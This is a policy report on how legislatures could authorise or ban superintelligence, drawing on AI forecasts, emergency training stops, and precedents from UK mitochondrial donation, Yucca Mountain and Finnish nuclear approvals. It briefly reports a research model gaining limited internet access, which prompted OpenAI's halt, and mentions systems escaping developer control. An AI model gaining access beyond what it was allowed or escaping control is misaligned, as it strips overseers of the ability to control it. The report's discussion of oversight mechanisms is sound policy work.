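The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly moved its forecasts earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster, Daniel, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the group thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and it gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

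These are judgments by people who have long expected rapid progress, and their main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. METR's figures for Anthropic give some idea of how strong such evidence is. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, but it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and according to Lorica it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

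Legislation has moved much more slowly. By the end of November 2026, S. 2938 was fourteen months old, and Legisletter lists no action on it after its referral to committee. In that time, AI would have made about 27 months' worth of progress at 1.9 times the old rate, or about 20 months' worth at 1.4 times. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the last day of 2026, the testing programme might not have started until the end of March 2027, and the plan for permanent oversight could have arrived as late as 26 December 2027. By then, on the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI might already have surpassed the experts who were supposed to write the plan.

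Legislators can hold the vote within days if the evidence is ready and the statute guarantees time for it. Passing the law that requires the vote takes longer, and until it passes, companies are free to build superintelligence. A legislature that waits for clear proof that superintelligence is near may therefore have no time left to forbid it.

The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a legislature could make them wrong by acting. They are a better reason to pass a ban early than to think a legislature is powerless.

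### A fast stop and a slow permission

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

No legislature could act in 35 seconds, and none should try. An emergency stop has to be quick, and whoever orders it can act on suspicion because a mistaken stop usually wastes only time and money. Permission to build superintelligence may be impossible to take back, so that decision can reasonably wait for evidence and debate. A statute could therefore let an official order a stop but require the legislature to grant permission. In September OpenAI made both decisions itself, choosing when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

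ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary quickly order a developer to stop if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule. The order could last six months at a time, and renewing it would require a statement to Parliament but no vote.

Restarting after a stop should not always need a vote. If OpenAI had known in September that it would need an Act of Congress to resume, it might have hesitated to stop over a model's limited internet access. Officials could be equally reluctant to intervene. A sensible rule would let officials end a stop if the work was lawful before it, and require a vote only for systems that cross the line into superintelligence.

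### Does a default of "no" make delay harmless?

Supporters of a ban can argue that a slow legislature does little damage once the ban is in force. If members are busy, confused or divided, building stays unlawful and they can take up the question again the next year. A company gains nothing by moving faster than Congress, because it cannot legally build until Congress approves. This is a strong argument if the ban works, since a legislature can correct an unnecessary delay much more easily than the release of a system nobody can control.

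Delay still does harm if people die during the wait from a disease that superintelligence would have cured. Casar told reporters that the Ban Act would leave some AI development alone and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". That is a good answer for a ban limited to superintelligence, but a weaker one for the Ban Act's pause, because a threshold of 10²⁵ operations almost certainly stops work on the successors of every leading model, including any that would have been safe and useful to doctors.

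Foreign competitors can also use the time. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and if so, Congress could take some months to debate. A lead of about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, would leave less time, since a review period like the one in the Atomic Energy Act can take several calendar months.

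## How did the UK Parliament come to approve mitochondrial donation?

In February 2015 the UK Parliament voted to permit mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that changes DNA in a way daughters can pass on to their own children. The vote is probably the closest precedent for an authorization vote on superintelligence. A statute had prohibited the treatment but let ministers propose an exception, which could take effect only if both Houses voted for it.

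### A ban with an exception built in

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply its energy. They carry 37 genes, separate from the roughly 20,000 in the nucleus, and children inherit mitochondria only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can damage organs that use a lot of energy, such as the heart and brain. Some affected children die in infancy, and doctors have no cure. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) estimates that these disorders affect about one birth in 5,000.

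Mitochondrial donation gives a child mitochondria from an egg donor instead of from the mother. The version British doctors have used is called pronuclear transfer. Embryologists fertilise one of the mother's eggs and one of the donor's, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's fertilised egg with the parents' nuclear DNA. In the other version, maternal spindle transfer, they make the exchange before fertilisation. Either way, nearly all the child's genes come from the two parents, and the donor supplies the 37 in the mitochondria.

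Researchers could carry out mitochondrial donation in a laboratory under licence, but clinics could not use the resulting embryos to start a pregnancy. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 allowed treatment only with eggs and embryos with unaltered nuclear and mitochondrial DNA. When Parliament revised the Act in 2008, it let ministers make an exception by regulations, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Each House would have to vote to approve the regulations.

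Ministers did not have to use the power, and the treatment would have stayed illegal if they never used it. So in 2008 MPs and peers accepted that they might one day approve the treatment, and they set limits in advance on what they could be asked to approve.

### Thirty years of preparation

After the first IVF baby was born in 1978, the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. Its 1984 report proposed a licensing body and the 14-day limit on embryo research that peers cited in January 2026. The committee chose 14 days because soon afterwards an embryo begins to form the line along which the body develops, and can no longer split into twins. An inspector can check such a limit by counting days. Parliament wrote the limit into the 1990 Act, which also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority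 (HFEA) to license clinics and research.

Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015), in *Research into Policy*, list the steps that followed. Most of them belonged to the Newcastle University team that developed the treatment, and they were answering critics who accused Parliament of rushing, so their dates are easier to trust than their opinion that it did not rush. The team applied for a research licence in May 2004 and received it sixteen months later. In 2010 it showed that pronuclear transfer was feasible in human embryos. The Health Secretary then asked the HFEA for a scientific review, and an expert panel reported in April 2011, March 2013 and June 2014.

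Each time, the panel found no evidence that the treatment was unsafe, which is weaker than finding that it was safe. The panel also recommended further experiments, which scientists had not finished when Parliament voted.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethical questions in medicine and biology, supported clinical use of mitochondrial donation in June 2012. It also acknowledged in its review that knowledge about the techniques could remain uncertain for several generations, as the MP Steve Baker later reminded the Commons.

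### Five ways of asking the public

The HFEA consulted the public in 2012 with help from Sciencewise, a government programme for public dialogue. The project cost £220,000 and used five methods.

| Method | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops in three cities, each group meeting twice | About 90 people, recruited to reflect the population | Broad support, with conditions |
| Face-to-face survey | 979 people at 175 locations | 56% positive, about 10% negative, the rest undecided or unsure |
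| Open meetings in London and Manchester | 92 people who chose to come | Mixed, but leaning in favour |
| Focus group and one interview | 7 people affected by mitochondrial disease | Families should be free to choose |
| Open questionnaire | 1,836 responses | More opposed than in favour |

The survey percentages come from HuffPost UK's *Three-Parent Babies*. *Public dialogue* (Humphris-Bach, 2015), an account by a member of Sciencewise, reports that the questionnaire was the only method in which opponents outnumbered supporters. In March 2013 the HFEA told ministers that the public generally supported the treatment, provided it was safe and regulated.

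Critics thought the HFEA had misread its own evidence. Cussins and Shanks (2013), in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?*, pointed to the questionnaire, which had by far the most participants. Of the 1,235 people who answered its main question, 502 called the techniques unacceptable, 349 accepted both techniques, and 106 accepted them with reservations. About 300 of the 503 people who sent separate letters and emails were also opposed. Cussins and Shanks concluded that the majority disagreed with the techniques. By their own figures, opponents clearly outnumbered supporters but fell slightly short of a majority, at about 46% of the two groups together.

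The result is a poor guide to opinion in the country as a whole, because people chose whether to respond and those with strong objections had the most reason to. The survey was better on this point, but its interviewers asked general questions about science and research before the harder ethical ones, which Cussins and Shanks called a classic way to get the desired answer. Watermeyer and Rowe (2013), the independent evaluators whom the sponsors hired, partly agreed. In *Evaluation of the project*, they judged the consultation a success overall but thought the survey's questions needed more precise wording and ordering.

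The workshops probably give the best evidence of informed opinion. Participants spent about five hours with a scientist at the first meeting and about five with a bioethicist at the second, where the organisers polled them three times. But 90 people is a small sample, and some in Cardiff doubted that their views would affect the decision.

The Department of Health held another consultation in 2014, on the draft regulations. By then ministers had announced that they wanted to allow the treatment. Of 1,857 responses, 1,152 opposed it, according to Fiona Bruce, the Conservative MP who led the opposition in the Commons. She also cited a ComRes poll from the weekend before the vote, in which 41% were against and 21% in favour.

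Differences in wording, and in what people had heard beforehand, probably explain most of the drop in support from 56% to 21% in two and a half years, rather than people changing their minds. A law that made superintelligence depend on "strong public buy-in" could face similarly conflicting polls unless it specified how to measure that buy-in. In 2015 Parliament did not have to choose between the polls, because only its own vote had legal force.

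### Ninety minutes in the Commons

MPs debated the regulations on 3 February 2015 and approved them by 382 votes to 128. The parties allowed a free vote, meaning they did not tell their MPs how to vote. Hansard (2015), the official record, shows that David Cameron, Nick Clegg and Ed Miliband, the leaders of the three largest parties, voted yes, while the Justice Secretary, Chris Grayling, voted no. John McDonnell and Zac Goldsmith, who signed the 2026 letter for a ban on superintelligence, voted on opposite sides.

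The Lords considered the regulations on 24 February. Lord Deben, a former Conservative minister, proposed an amendment asking the House to refuse approval and the government not to try again until a joint committee of both Houses had reported on safety and legality. UK Parliament's *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation* (2015) shows that the recorded vote was on this amendment, which peers rejected by 280 to 48. They then agreed to the regulations. Many accounts mistakenly give those figures as the vote on the regulations themselves.

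Lord Hunt reminded peers that he had asked them 14 years earlier to extend embryo research to more diseases, according to Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015 Debate* (2015). He would open the superintelligence debate 11 years later.

### Were the objections good ones?

Opponents complained first about time. The Commons had 90 minutes, and the Speaker cut backbench speeches to six minutes and then to four. Luciana Berger, who spoke for the Labour opposition in favour of the regulations, could not say whether the treatment would leave some mitochondrial disease untouched. (It would, because faults in nuclear DNA also cause it. The minister confirmed this just before the vote.)

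Supporters replied that Parliament had been working on the subject for years. Members had asked more than 200 written and oral questions, and MPs had debated the safety reviews in September 2014 on a motion from Bruce herself (Hansard, 2014). This is a fair answer to the charge of haste, but *Sharpening the cutting edge*, a scholarly review of the debates inside and outside Parliament, identified ten areas that participants had neglected or not treated in enough depth.

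The complaint that nobody could amend the regulations is harder to answer. Bruce put down an alternative motion, but the House could not vote on it. Her main ethical objection was to pronuclear transfer, which destroys a fertilised egg each time. Maternal spindle transfer avoids this, so an MP who shared her view might have wanted to approve only that technique. But the regulations covered both, and MPs had to accept or reject them as a whole. A vote on superintelligence under the same procedure could force a similar choice, for example between accepting a developer's weak security plan and rejecting the whole project.

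Several MPs objected that the panel's recommended experiments were incomplete. Robert Flello, a Labour MP, raised an earlier attempt in China, in which a woman became pregnant with triplets, none of whom survived. Liz McInnes, another Labour MP, answered that the doctor responsible had blamed the multiple pregnancy, and that one patient was not a proper trial. Richard Drax said nobody had tested the procedure on primates. The minister, Jane Ellison, replied that spindle transfer had worked in them, but her answer did not cover pronuclear transfer, the technique Newcastle later used.

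The government's main reply to safety concerns was that Parliament's approval would not by itself allow treatment to begin. The HFEA would still have to license a clinic and then approve each patient. David Willetts, a former science minister, said MPs were only deciding whether they objected in principle. Sir Edward Leigh, a Conservative opponent, called this an illusion and said Parliament was making the final decision.

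Both were partly right. The second stage did delay treatment for more evidence, since no clinic offered it until 2017 and the Newcastle team published further laboratory tests before then. But by the time the team reported its results in 2025, the HFEA had approved all 32 applications it had decided. Parliament's vote was the last point at which anyone refused, or came close to refusing, to allow the treatment.

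Bruce worried most about descendants. A girl born after the treatment will pass the donor's mitochondria to her children, who cannot consent, and Bruce said "there will be no going back" for them or for society. Berger saw this inheritance as a benefit because it could also free later generations from a disease that had killed children in their families. How one weighs these arguments depends on how likely the treatment is to cause harm that appears only generations later, and no experiment could have settled that by 2015.

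The two sides also disagreed about whether the treatment was genetic modification. Ellison said it was not, using a working definition that counted only changes to nuclear DNA. Bruce pointed out that an HFEA consultation document had said pronuclear transfer "involves genetically modifying a human embryo". The dispute had no legal effect, because the 2008 Act described the procedure without using the term "genetic modification". A ban on superintelligence would depend much more on its wording, as the rival definitions in the bills show.

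### What happened to the patients

The regulations came into force on 29 October 2015. Almost ten years later, McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues published the first clinical results from Newcastle in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (2025). Seven women had given birth to eight children, four girls and four boys, including identical twins. Another woman was pregnant.

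All eight babies were healthy at birth. Doctors could not detect the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of them. In the other three, it made up between 5% and 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in the blood, below the level that causes disease. Three children had health problems later. One developed an irregular heartbeat and high levels of fat in the blood, both of which responded to treatment. Another had a form of infant epilepsy that stopped without treatment, and a third had a urinary infection. McFarland and colleagues could not tell whether mitochondrial donation had contributed to the first two cases, partly because IVF and the mothers' own illnesses also raise the risk of problems.

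The treatment often failed to produce a pregnancy. Eight of the 22 women whose eggs were fertilised became pregnant, about the same proportion as with ordinary embryo testing, in which doctors choose the embryo with the fewest faulty mitochondria. But each transferred embryo was only about half as likely to lead to a pregnancy (20%, against 39% for embryo testing). Hyslop and colleagues also report no pregnancies among the seven women with either of two better-known mutations.

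Doctors offered donation only to women whom embryo testing was unlikely to help, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two methods, as The Niche's *Early encouraging mitochondrial donation study produced 8 babies but long road ahead* (2025) points out. The post also called the results impressive. The Niche is the blog of Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell scientist who had warned Parliament in an open letter before the vote that approval would probably be a historic mistake.

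The main remaining uncertainty is whether the mother's faulty mitochondria could multiply. The transfer carries a few of them into the donor's egg, and in about a fifth of the stem-cell lines that scientists have grown from such embryos, the mother's type eventually replaced the donor's completely. In one of six babies whose parents had used spindle transfer to treat infertility, 40–60% of the mitochondria were the mother's type. The Newcastle doctors could test only easily reached tissues, such as blood and urine, so they do not know the levels in the heart or brain. Callaway (2025), a reporter for Nature, writes that two of the three children with detectable levels are girls who might pass the mutations on.

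So far these results support the MPs who voted yes, although with only eight children, all still young, a rare or late harm could have gone unseen. The treatment has also remained on a small scale. In the debate, supporters spoke of almost 2,500 women at risk of passing on the disease.

### The American and Australian routes

The United States stopped the treatment without holding a separate vote on it. In December 2015 Congress added a provision to its annual spending law that bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application for a trial that involves embryos with heritable genetic modifications. Nobody can lawfully run such a trial without applying to the FDA, so the provision works as a ban. Two months later, an expert committee that the FDA had asked for advice concluded that trials could be ethical if doctors began with male embryos only, because men do not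 pass on their mitochondria, but the FDA could not act on the advice.

The American ban expires with each spending law, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Members can reconsider the ban every year, but they vote on it together with the funding of whole departments, and few would hold up that funding over embryo research. Attaching a ban on superintelligence to a spending law could get it through Congress quickly, but the yearly renewals would be a poor way to find out whether legislators wanted to lift it.

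Australia legalised the treatment in 2022 on a conscience vote, as Australians call a free vote. Its parliament used a full Act, known as Maeve's Law after a child with mitochondrial disease, so members could propose changes to the text. Some opponents asked the Senate to remove pronuclear transfer from the list of permitted techniques, an option British MPs did not have. According to *The Parliamentary Inquiry into Mitochondrial Donation Law Reform (Maeve's Law) Bill 2021*, 39 of the 56 submissions to a Senate inquiry were in favour. In *Public attitudes towards novel reproductive technologies*, 11 of 14 members of a citizens' jury supported the treatment after hearing from experts.

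The Australian Act is more cautious than the British law. It first allows research, training and a clinical trial. Even if the trial succeeds, ordinary clinics can offer the treatment only after the government makes further regulations.

### What could a superintelligence law borrow?

The order of events is the most useful part to copy. Parliament banned the treatment before anyone could perform it, and specified how a later Parliament could permit it. The Newcastle team then had to produce evidence and persuade the public, because its patients could not receive the treatment without a vote. A company that needed a vote before it could build superintelligence would have a similar reason to be open about its safety research.

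Parliament also faced a narrow question. When opponents predicted designer babies, Ellison could answer that the Act allowed regulations only for serious mitochondrial disease, so anything further would need new primary legislation. A superintelligence statute could likewise require a separate vote for each system. But it would be much harder to limit what each system is for, because a superintelligence can by definition do nearly everything. A system permitted only for medical research would still have its other abilities.

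Researchers tested mitochondrial donation in stages, first in mice and monkeys and then in human embryos, which they had to destroy within 14 days. Developers can likewise study weaker AI systems first, but a superintelligence may behave differently from them. Legislators should also demand more than the HFEA's panel did. The panel's standard of "no evidence that it is unsafe" was arguably enough when a few fully informed families were choosing between this risk and a known disease, but it is far too low for a system that might endanger everyone.

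The HFEA's power to make a second decision after Parliament's probably did most to win the vote, because MPs could say yes without being sure that the treatment was safe. A similar arrangement for superintelligence could make legislators careless, if each of them assumed that officials would catch any mistake. The HFEA also decided each patient's case separately and could learn from earlier ones, whereas the first approval of superintelligence might be the only one that mattered.

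The scale of the risk is also very different. If mitochondrial donation had gone badly, it would have been terrible for a small number of children, their families and perhaps their descendants, but it would not have harmed anyone else. Doctors also had time to notice problems, because pregnancies came one at a time and the team examined the children as they grew. After one child developed an irregular heartbeat, the team added a heart check for all of them.

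Above all, the authorities kept the power to stop mitochondrial donation. If the first births had gone wrong, the HFEA could have refused the next application, and ministers could have withdrawn the regulations. Parliament could withdraw permission for a superintelligence just as easily, but that would not shut down a system that had already escaped its developer's control.

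## What happened when legislatures voted on nuclear sites?

The risk of a nuclear waste repository falls mostly on the people who live near it, whether they want it or not, while the risk of mitochondrial donation fell on families who had asked for the treatment. The United States and Finland both began searching for a place to bury spent reactor fuel in the early 1980s, and both gave the national legislature a vote on the site. Finland's Parliament approved a site in 2001, and the repository is nearly finished. Congress approved a site in Nevada in 2002, but no fuel has been buried there, and the federal government is now looking at other states.

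### The timetable of 1982

Spent fuel can stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the US Department of Energy responsible for burying it deep underground. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal*, Congress hoped that a scientific process with several stages would ease the politics of forcing the site on one community. The main steps were:

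1. The department studies several sites.
2. The President recommends one of them to Congress.
3. The state's governor or legislature has 60 days to object. If neither does, the choice takes effect without a vote in Congress.
4. If the state objects, the site is rejected unless a joint resolution approving it passes both houses within 90 days of continuous session and becomes law.
5. The department applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the safety regulator, for permission to build.

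Congress therefore had to vote only if the state objected. After an objection, the site was rejected unless Congress approved it. Members could not attach conditions to their approval. The U.S. Code's *Review of repository site selection* gives the full wording of the resolution, with blanks for the site, the objecting state and the date.

The Act also had the department sign contracts with the owners of nuclear reactors. The owners paid a fee, and the department promised to start collecting their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. It made this promise before anyone had chosen a site.

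By 1987 the department had narrowed the search to Nevada, Texas and Washington State. Congress, worried about the cost of studying three sites, then used a large budget bill to amend the Act to allow only Yucca Mountain, a ridge about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington State, while Nevada had four members of Congress in total. Many Nevadans still call the amendment the "Screw Nevada bill".

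The Congressional Research Service's *Yucca Mountain* (2015) explains that the amendments kept the later steps, so Nevada could still object. But Congress would now be voting on the only candidate site, and rejecting it would mean starting the search again.

### The override of 2002

President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain as a nuclear waste site on 15 February 2002. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, a Republican like Bush, objected on 8 April. A month later, the House of Representatives voted 306 to 117 to override his objection.

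The resolution was harder to pass in the Senate, where the majority leader, Tom Daschle, opposed the site and did not want to schedule a vote. But the Act allowed any senator to propose taking up the resolution, and Frank Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, did so on 9 July. The Senate voted 60 to 39 to take it up, then passed it by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Bush signed it on 23 July, 106 days after Nevada's objection.

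The expedited procedure worked as its drafters intended, which is good evidence that a statute can guarantee a vote even when a powerful leader would rather not hold one.

Requiring a vote did not guarantee that members had the evidence they needed. Before Congress voted on the Nevada site, its auditors reported in December 2001 that the Energy Department still had 293 pieces of technical work to finish for the regulator. Supporters answered that a yes vote would only let the department apply for a licence and that experts would then decide whether the site was safe, but the experts have never reached a decision. David Willetts made much the same argument as these supporters when he spoke to the Commons about mitochondrial donation in 2015.

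### What the vote left open

The resolution overrode Nevada's objection and required the department to apply for a licence. Nevada challenged it as unconstitutional, and a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in July 2004.

In the same ruling, however, the court struck down a central safety rule, the Environmental Protection Agency's requirement that the repository meet radiation limits for 10,000 years. The law required the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, whose experts had found that the highest doses might come after hundreds of thousands of years. Congress had approved the site two years before the court found the safety standard unlawful. In 2008, the agency extended the standard to a million years.

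The U.S. Code's *Site approval and construction authorization* required the department to apply for permission to build within 90 days of the approval. The department applied in June 2008, more than five years late.

By then Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had fought the project for two decades, had become majority leader, and Barack Obama promised during his presidential campaign to stop it. In March 2010 Obama's energy department tried to withdraw the application for good. The commission's licensing judges refused, because Congress had required the commission to decide on it. Congress then stopped funding the project, and the commission halted its review in 2011.

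In August 2013 the appeals court ordered the commission to resume work with the $11.1 million it had left, although the judges knew this was far too little to finish. The commission's staff completed their safety report in January 2015. They found that the design would meet the long-term safety requirements, but advised against allowing construction, partly because the department lacked the necessary land and water rights. Nevada had refused to grant the water rights. The hearings on the state's many technical objections never restarted.

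Congress stopped the project by leaving its funding out of the budget, without repealing the 2002 approval. Nevada had lost the vote but could still oppose the site through its courts, water officials and senators.

### The position in 2026

Yucca Mountain is still the only place where the law allows the department to build a repository. Donald Trump's first administration asked Congress for money to restart the licensing and did not get it. In 2020, an election year, Trump pledged to side with Nevada, which effectively ended the project, according to The Washington Times (2026).

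In July 2026 a leaked White House plan proposed storing the waste in willing states instead (Northey and Camacho, 2026, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*). The Department of Energy has since signed memoranda with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho. Nevada's two senators responded with a bill to block Yucca Mountain permanently (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*). The department still pays for security at the site (*FY 2027 Congressional Justification*).

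The waste has stayed where the reactors produced it. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, counts 80 storage sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor. Reactor owners sued because the department broke its promise to collect the fuel, and by the end of September 2025 the government had paid them $12.2 billion. The final bill will be much larger. The Heritage Foundation's *America Can’t Duck and Cover From Washington’s Nuclear Waste Disposal Failure* cites an audit that puts taxpayers' liability at $44.5 billion, and the American Action Forum expects the government to owe almost $62 billion by 2030. Both groups are conservative think tanks that favour nuclear power.

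Nevada's resistance did not cause all of the delay. The department missed its 1998 deadline four years before Congress voted, and its application was years late. But a site the state had accepted would probably have shortened the later delay.

### Finland's decision in principle

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 required political approval near the start of a project. A company that wanted to build a reactor or a repository asked the government for a "decision in principle" that the project was in line with the overall good of society. The government could agree only if the local council had consented and the radiation safety authority, STUK, had found no obvious obstacle in a preliminary review. Parliament could then let the decision stand or reverse it, but could not amend it. The company still needed government licences to build and, later, to operate.

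Neither the government nor Parliament could overrule the council's veto, whereas Congress could overrule Nevada's by joint resolution.

Posiva, a company owned by two Finnish nuclear power producers, studied four sites in detail and chose Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki that already had two reactors. Eurajoki's council consented in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7. The government approved the repository that December, and Parliament ratified the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

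Votes on reactors were much closer:

| Vote in Parliament | Project | For and against | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | A fifth reactor | 90 to 107 | The project ended |
| May 2001 | Repository at Olkiluoto | 159 to 3 | Posiva built it; STUK backed the operating licence in August 2026 |
| May 2002 | Olkiluoto 3 reactor | 107 to 92 | Regular production began in April 2023, about 14 years late |
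| July 2010 | Olkiluoto 4 reactor | 120 to 72 | The company let the permission lapse in 2015 |
| July 2010 | Fennovoima's reactor | 121 to 71 | The company changed its supplier and needed another vote |
| December 2014 | Fennovoima's revised plan | 115 to 74 | The company cancelled the Russian contract in 2022 |

The 1993 refusal showed that ratification was more than a formality, because Parliament overturned the government's approval of the reactor. This was probably possible partly because parties did not tell their members how to vote. Riiheläinen (2026) writes in a newspaper column, *Uusia fennovoimia ja uniper-diilejä tulee väistämättä*, that Finland's Parliament has always treated nuclear power as a question of conscience and that members were free in practice. Party politics still played a role, and the Greens left the governing coalition over nuclear power in both 2002 and 2014.

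Finland's Parliament approved three new reactors between 2002 and 2014, and companies built one. Fennovoima's original application had named French and Japanese suppliers, so the company needed Parliament's approval again when it switched to Rosatom, the Russian state company. Members approved the switch nine months after Russia annexed Crimea. Fennovoima cancelled the contract in 2022, after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. Several members had warned about depending on Russia, but the majority accepted the risk, and they could not have learned the outcome from a safety review.

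STUK's favourable statement on the repository led the environment minister, Sari Multala, to predict that the government would grant the operating licence unanimously, according to Demokraatti's *Ympäristöministeri* (2026). In mid-November Larson still listed no country with a permanent repository for commercial spent fuel, and Finland will almost certainly be the first to have one.

### Why did the two countries end up so differently?

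Many people attribute the different outcomes in Finland and Nevada to local consent. The Finnish municipality of Eurajoki accepted a repository it had the power to refuse, whereas Congress overrode Nevada's refusal. The US government seems to accept this explanation, since it now prefers willing states. But the comparison depends on who counts as local. The commissioners of Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, wrote to the energy secretary in 2012 that they would accept the repository. The opposition came from the state as a whole, where most people live in or near Las Vegas. If American law had required the county's consent, as Finnish law required the municipality's, the county might have given it.

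Consent was not sufficient in Finland either. Pyhäjoki, the municipality Fennovoima had chosen, also agreed to its reactor, and nobody built it.

Trust may explain why Eurajoki agreed. In June 2026 Juha Viitala, a Social Democrat who has lived near the Olkiluoto reactors for 45 years, told the Finnish Parliament that local acceptance had grown as people understood nuclear power better (Eduskunta minutes, *Punkt i protokollet PR 67/2026 rd*, 2026). Nevada had less reason to trust federal assurances, because the government had tested nuclear weapons there for four decades, at first in the open air, and then picked the state for the repository in a budget bill. The role of trust is plausible but hard to test, because people also trust a project more when it goes well.

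Finland and the United States started at about the same time. Finland's government decided in 1983 to choose a site by 2000 and open a repository around 2020. It met the first date and missed the second by at least six years. The American deadline of 1998 left much less time. Congress cut the search short in 1987 and gave up the chance to show that Nevada had the best rock of the three finalists.

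Both countries also offered money. Under the 1987 amendments, Nevada would receive $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once fuel arrived, if it gave up its right to object. Nevada never accepted. Eurajoki collects property tax from the site, and Posiva agreed to rent a manor house from the municipality and lend it money for a new home for elderly people. Both sums were modest. The money may have helped persuade Eurajoki, which was already inclined to agree, but there is little reason to think a larger offer would have changed Nevada's answer.

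Party control explains less than it seems to. About a hundred House Democrats voted for the site in 2002. Obama, a Democrat, later tried to end the project, but Trump, a Republican, also abandoned it in 2020. Both presidents wanted to win Nevada, a swing state.

Who paid for the work after the vote deserves more attention as an explanation. In Finland, companies that produce nuclear waste must dispose of it and set aside the money in a state fund, a rule the new law keeps. Once Parliament had agreed, Posiva could carry on with the work. American reactor owners paid fees too, but the department could spend them only if Congress released the money each year. Opponents who had lost in 2002 could therefore try to block the work again in every budget.

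Two countries are too few to show which of these causes mattered most, or whether any of them would have been enough alone. Finland also has a small population and no state governments that could sue the national one. But the cases do show that a large majority doesn't guarantee a project will go ahead. The American project won comfortable majorities in both houses of Congress in 2002 and still stopped.

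### Finland gives up its vote

On 17 June 2026 Finland's Parliament passed a new Nuclear Energy Act by 126 votes to 61, with 12 members absent (Eduskunta, *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp*, 2026). From 1 January 2027 the government alone will make the decision in principle, and Parliament will receive a report. A single ministry will decide for reactors with a heat output of up to 50 megawatts.

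The local council keeps its veto, but at a later stage. The decision in principle will no longer settle the site or the technology in detail, so a company will need the council's consent before it can apply for a construction licence. Finland's association of municipalities wanted consent to be required for the decision in principle too if the company already had a site in mind (Kuntaliitto, 2025).

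The government wanted to attract investment, particularly in small reactors, by making approval faster and more predictable. The economic affairs committee argued that Parliament would still decide what makes nuclear power acceptable by writing the conditions into the Act. The committee's report, Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026), adds that the constitutional law committee found no conflict with parliamentary government.

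That defence is reasonable for the twentieth small reactor of a familiar design, but weaker for a large or unusual project, because members who write general conditions cannot foresee every case. Opposition members of the committee proposed a compromise in which Parliament would still decide on large reactors and the government would decide on small ones. They wanted democratic backing for projects with such far-reaching effects, according to Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd* (2026). Minja Koskela of the Left Alliance argued more strongly that nobody should bypass Parliament when judging what is good for society, because Parliament represents all of society.

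The 61 votes against the Act are a poor measure of support for this view. The Social Democrats opposed it mainly because it no longer banned nuclear weapons from Finland, and said it was otherwise acceptable.

Estonia, which has no reactors, moved the opposite way in the same week. Its parliament, the Riigikogu, reports that it added a requirement for its own approval to the government's nuclear bill, then passed the bill 63 to 10 with one abstention. (Hawaii requires more, a two-thirds vote in each house.) A legislature may value such a vote most when a technology is new to the country and lose interest as projects become routine. A requirement to vote on superintelligence could disappear in the same way, because if the first approved system seemed to work well, companies would soon question the need for a vote on the next one.

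### What would carry over to superintelligence?

After Congress approved Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy still had to keep asking for money, water and a licence. Opponents could refuse at each point, and the repository never opened. This history could make legislators worry too little about approving superintelligence by mistake. An AI company that won an authorization vote might already have its investors' money and its chips, and could start training the next day. It would face similar obstacles only if the statute created them, for example by requiring separate permission to train a system, use it inside the company and release it.

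Two rules in Finland's old law are better models. Permission came with a deadline, so the 2010 vote could not authorize Olkiluoto 4 decades later. Fennovoima also had to go back to Parliament when it changed a central part of its plan. A superintelligence law could likewise make permission expire after a year or two, and require another vote if the design, safety plan or owner changed.

The order of vote and licence matters more for superintelligence than it did for the Finnish repository. Parliament could safely approve the repository in 2001, long before the final safety review, because the dangerous step was putting fuel underground, and STUK could still object before Posiva did that. With superintelligence, building the system may itself be the dangerous step. A legislature could still vote early on whether the country wants superintelligence at all, so that a company doesn't spend billions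 on something the public rejects. But this vote should not permit anyone to build it. The company would need a second vote, after the safety review and before training.

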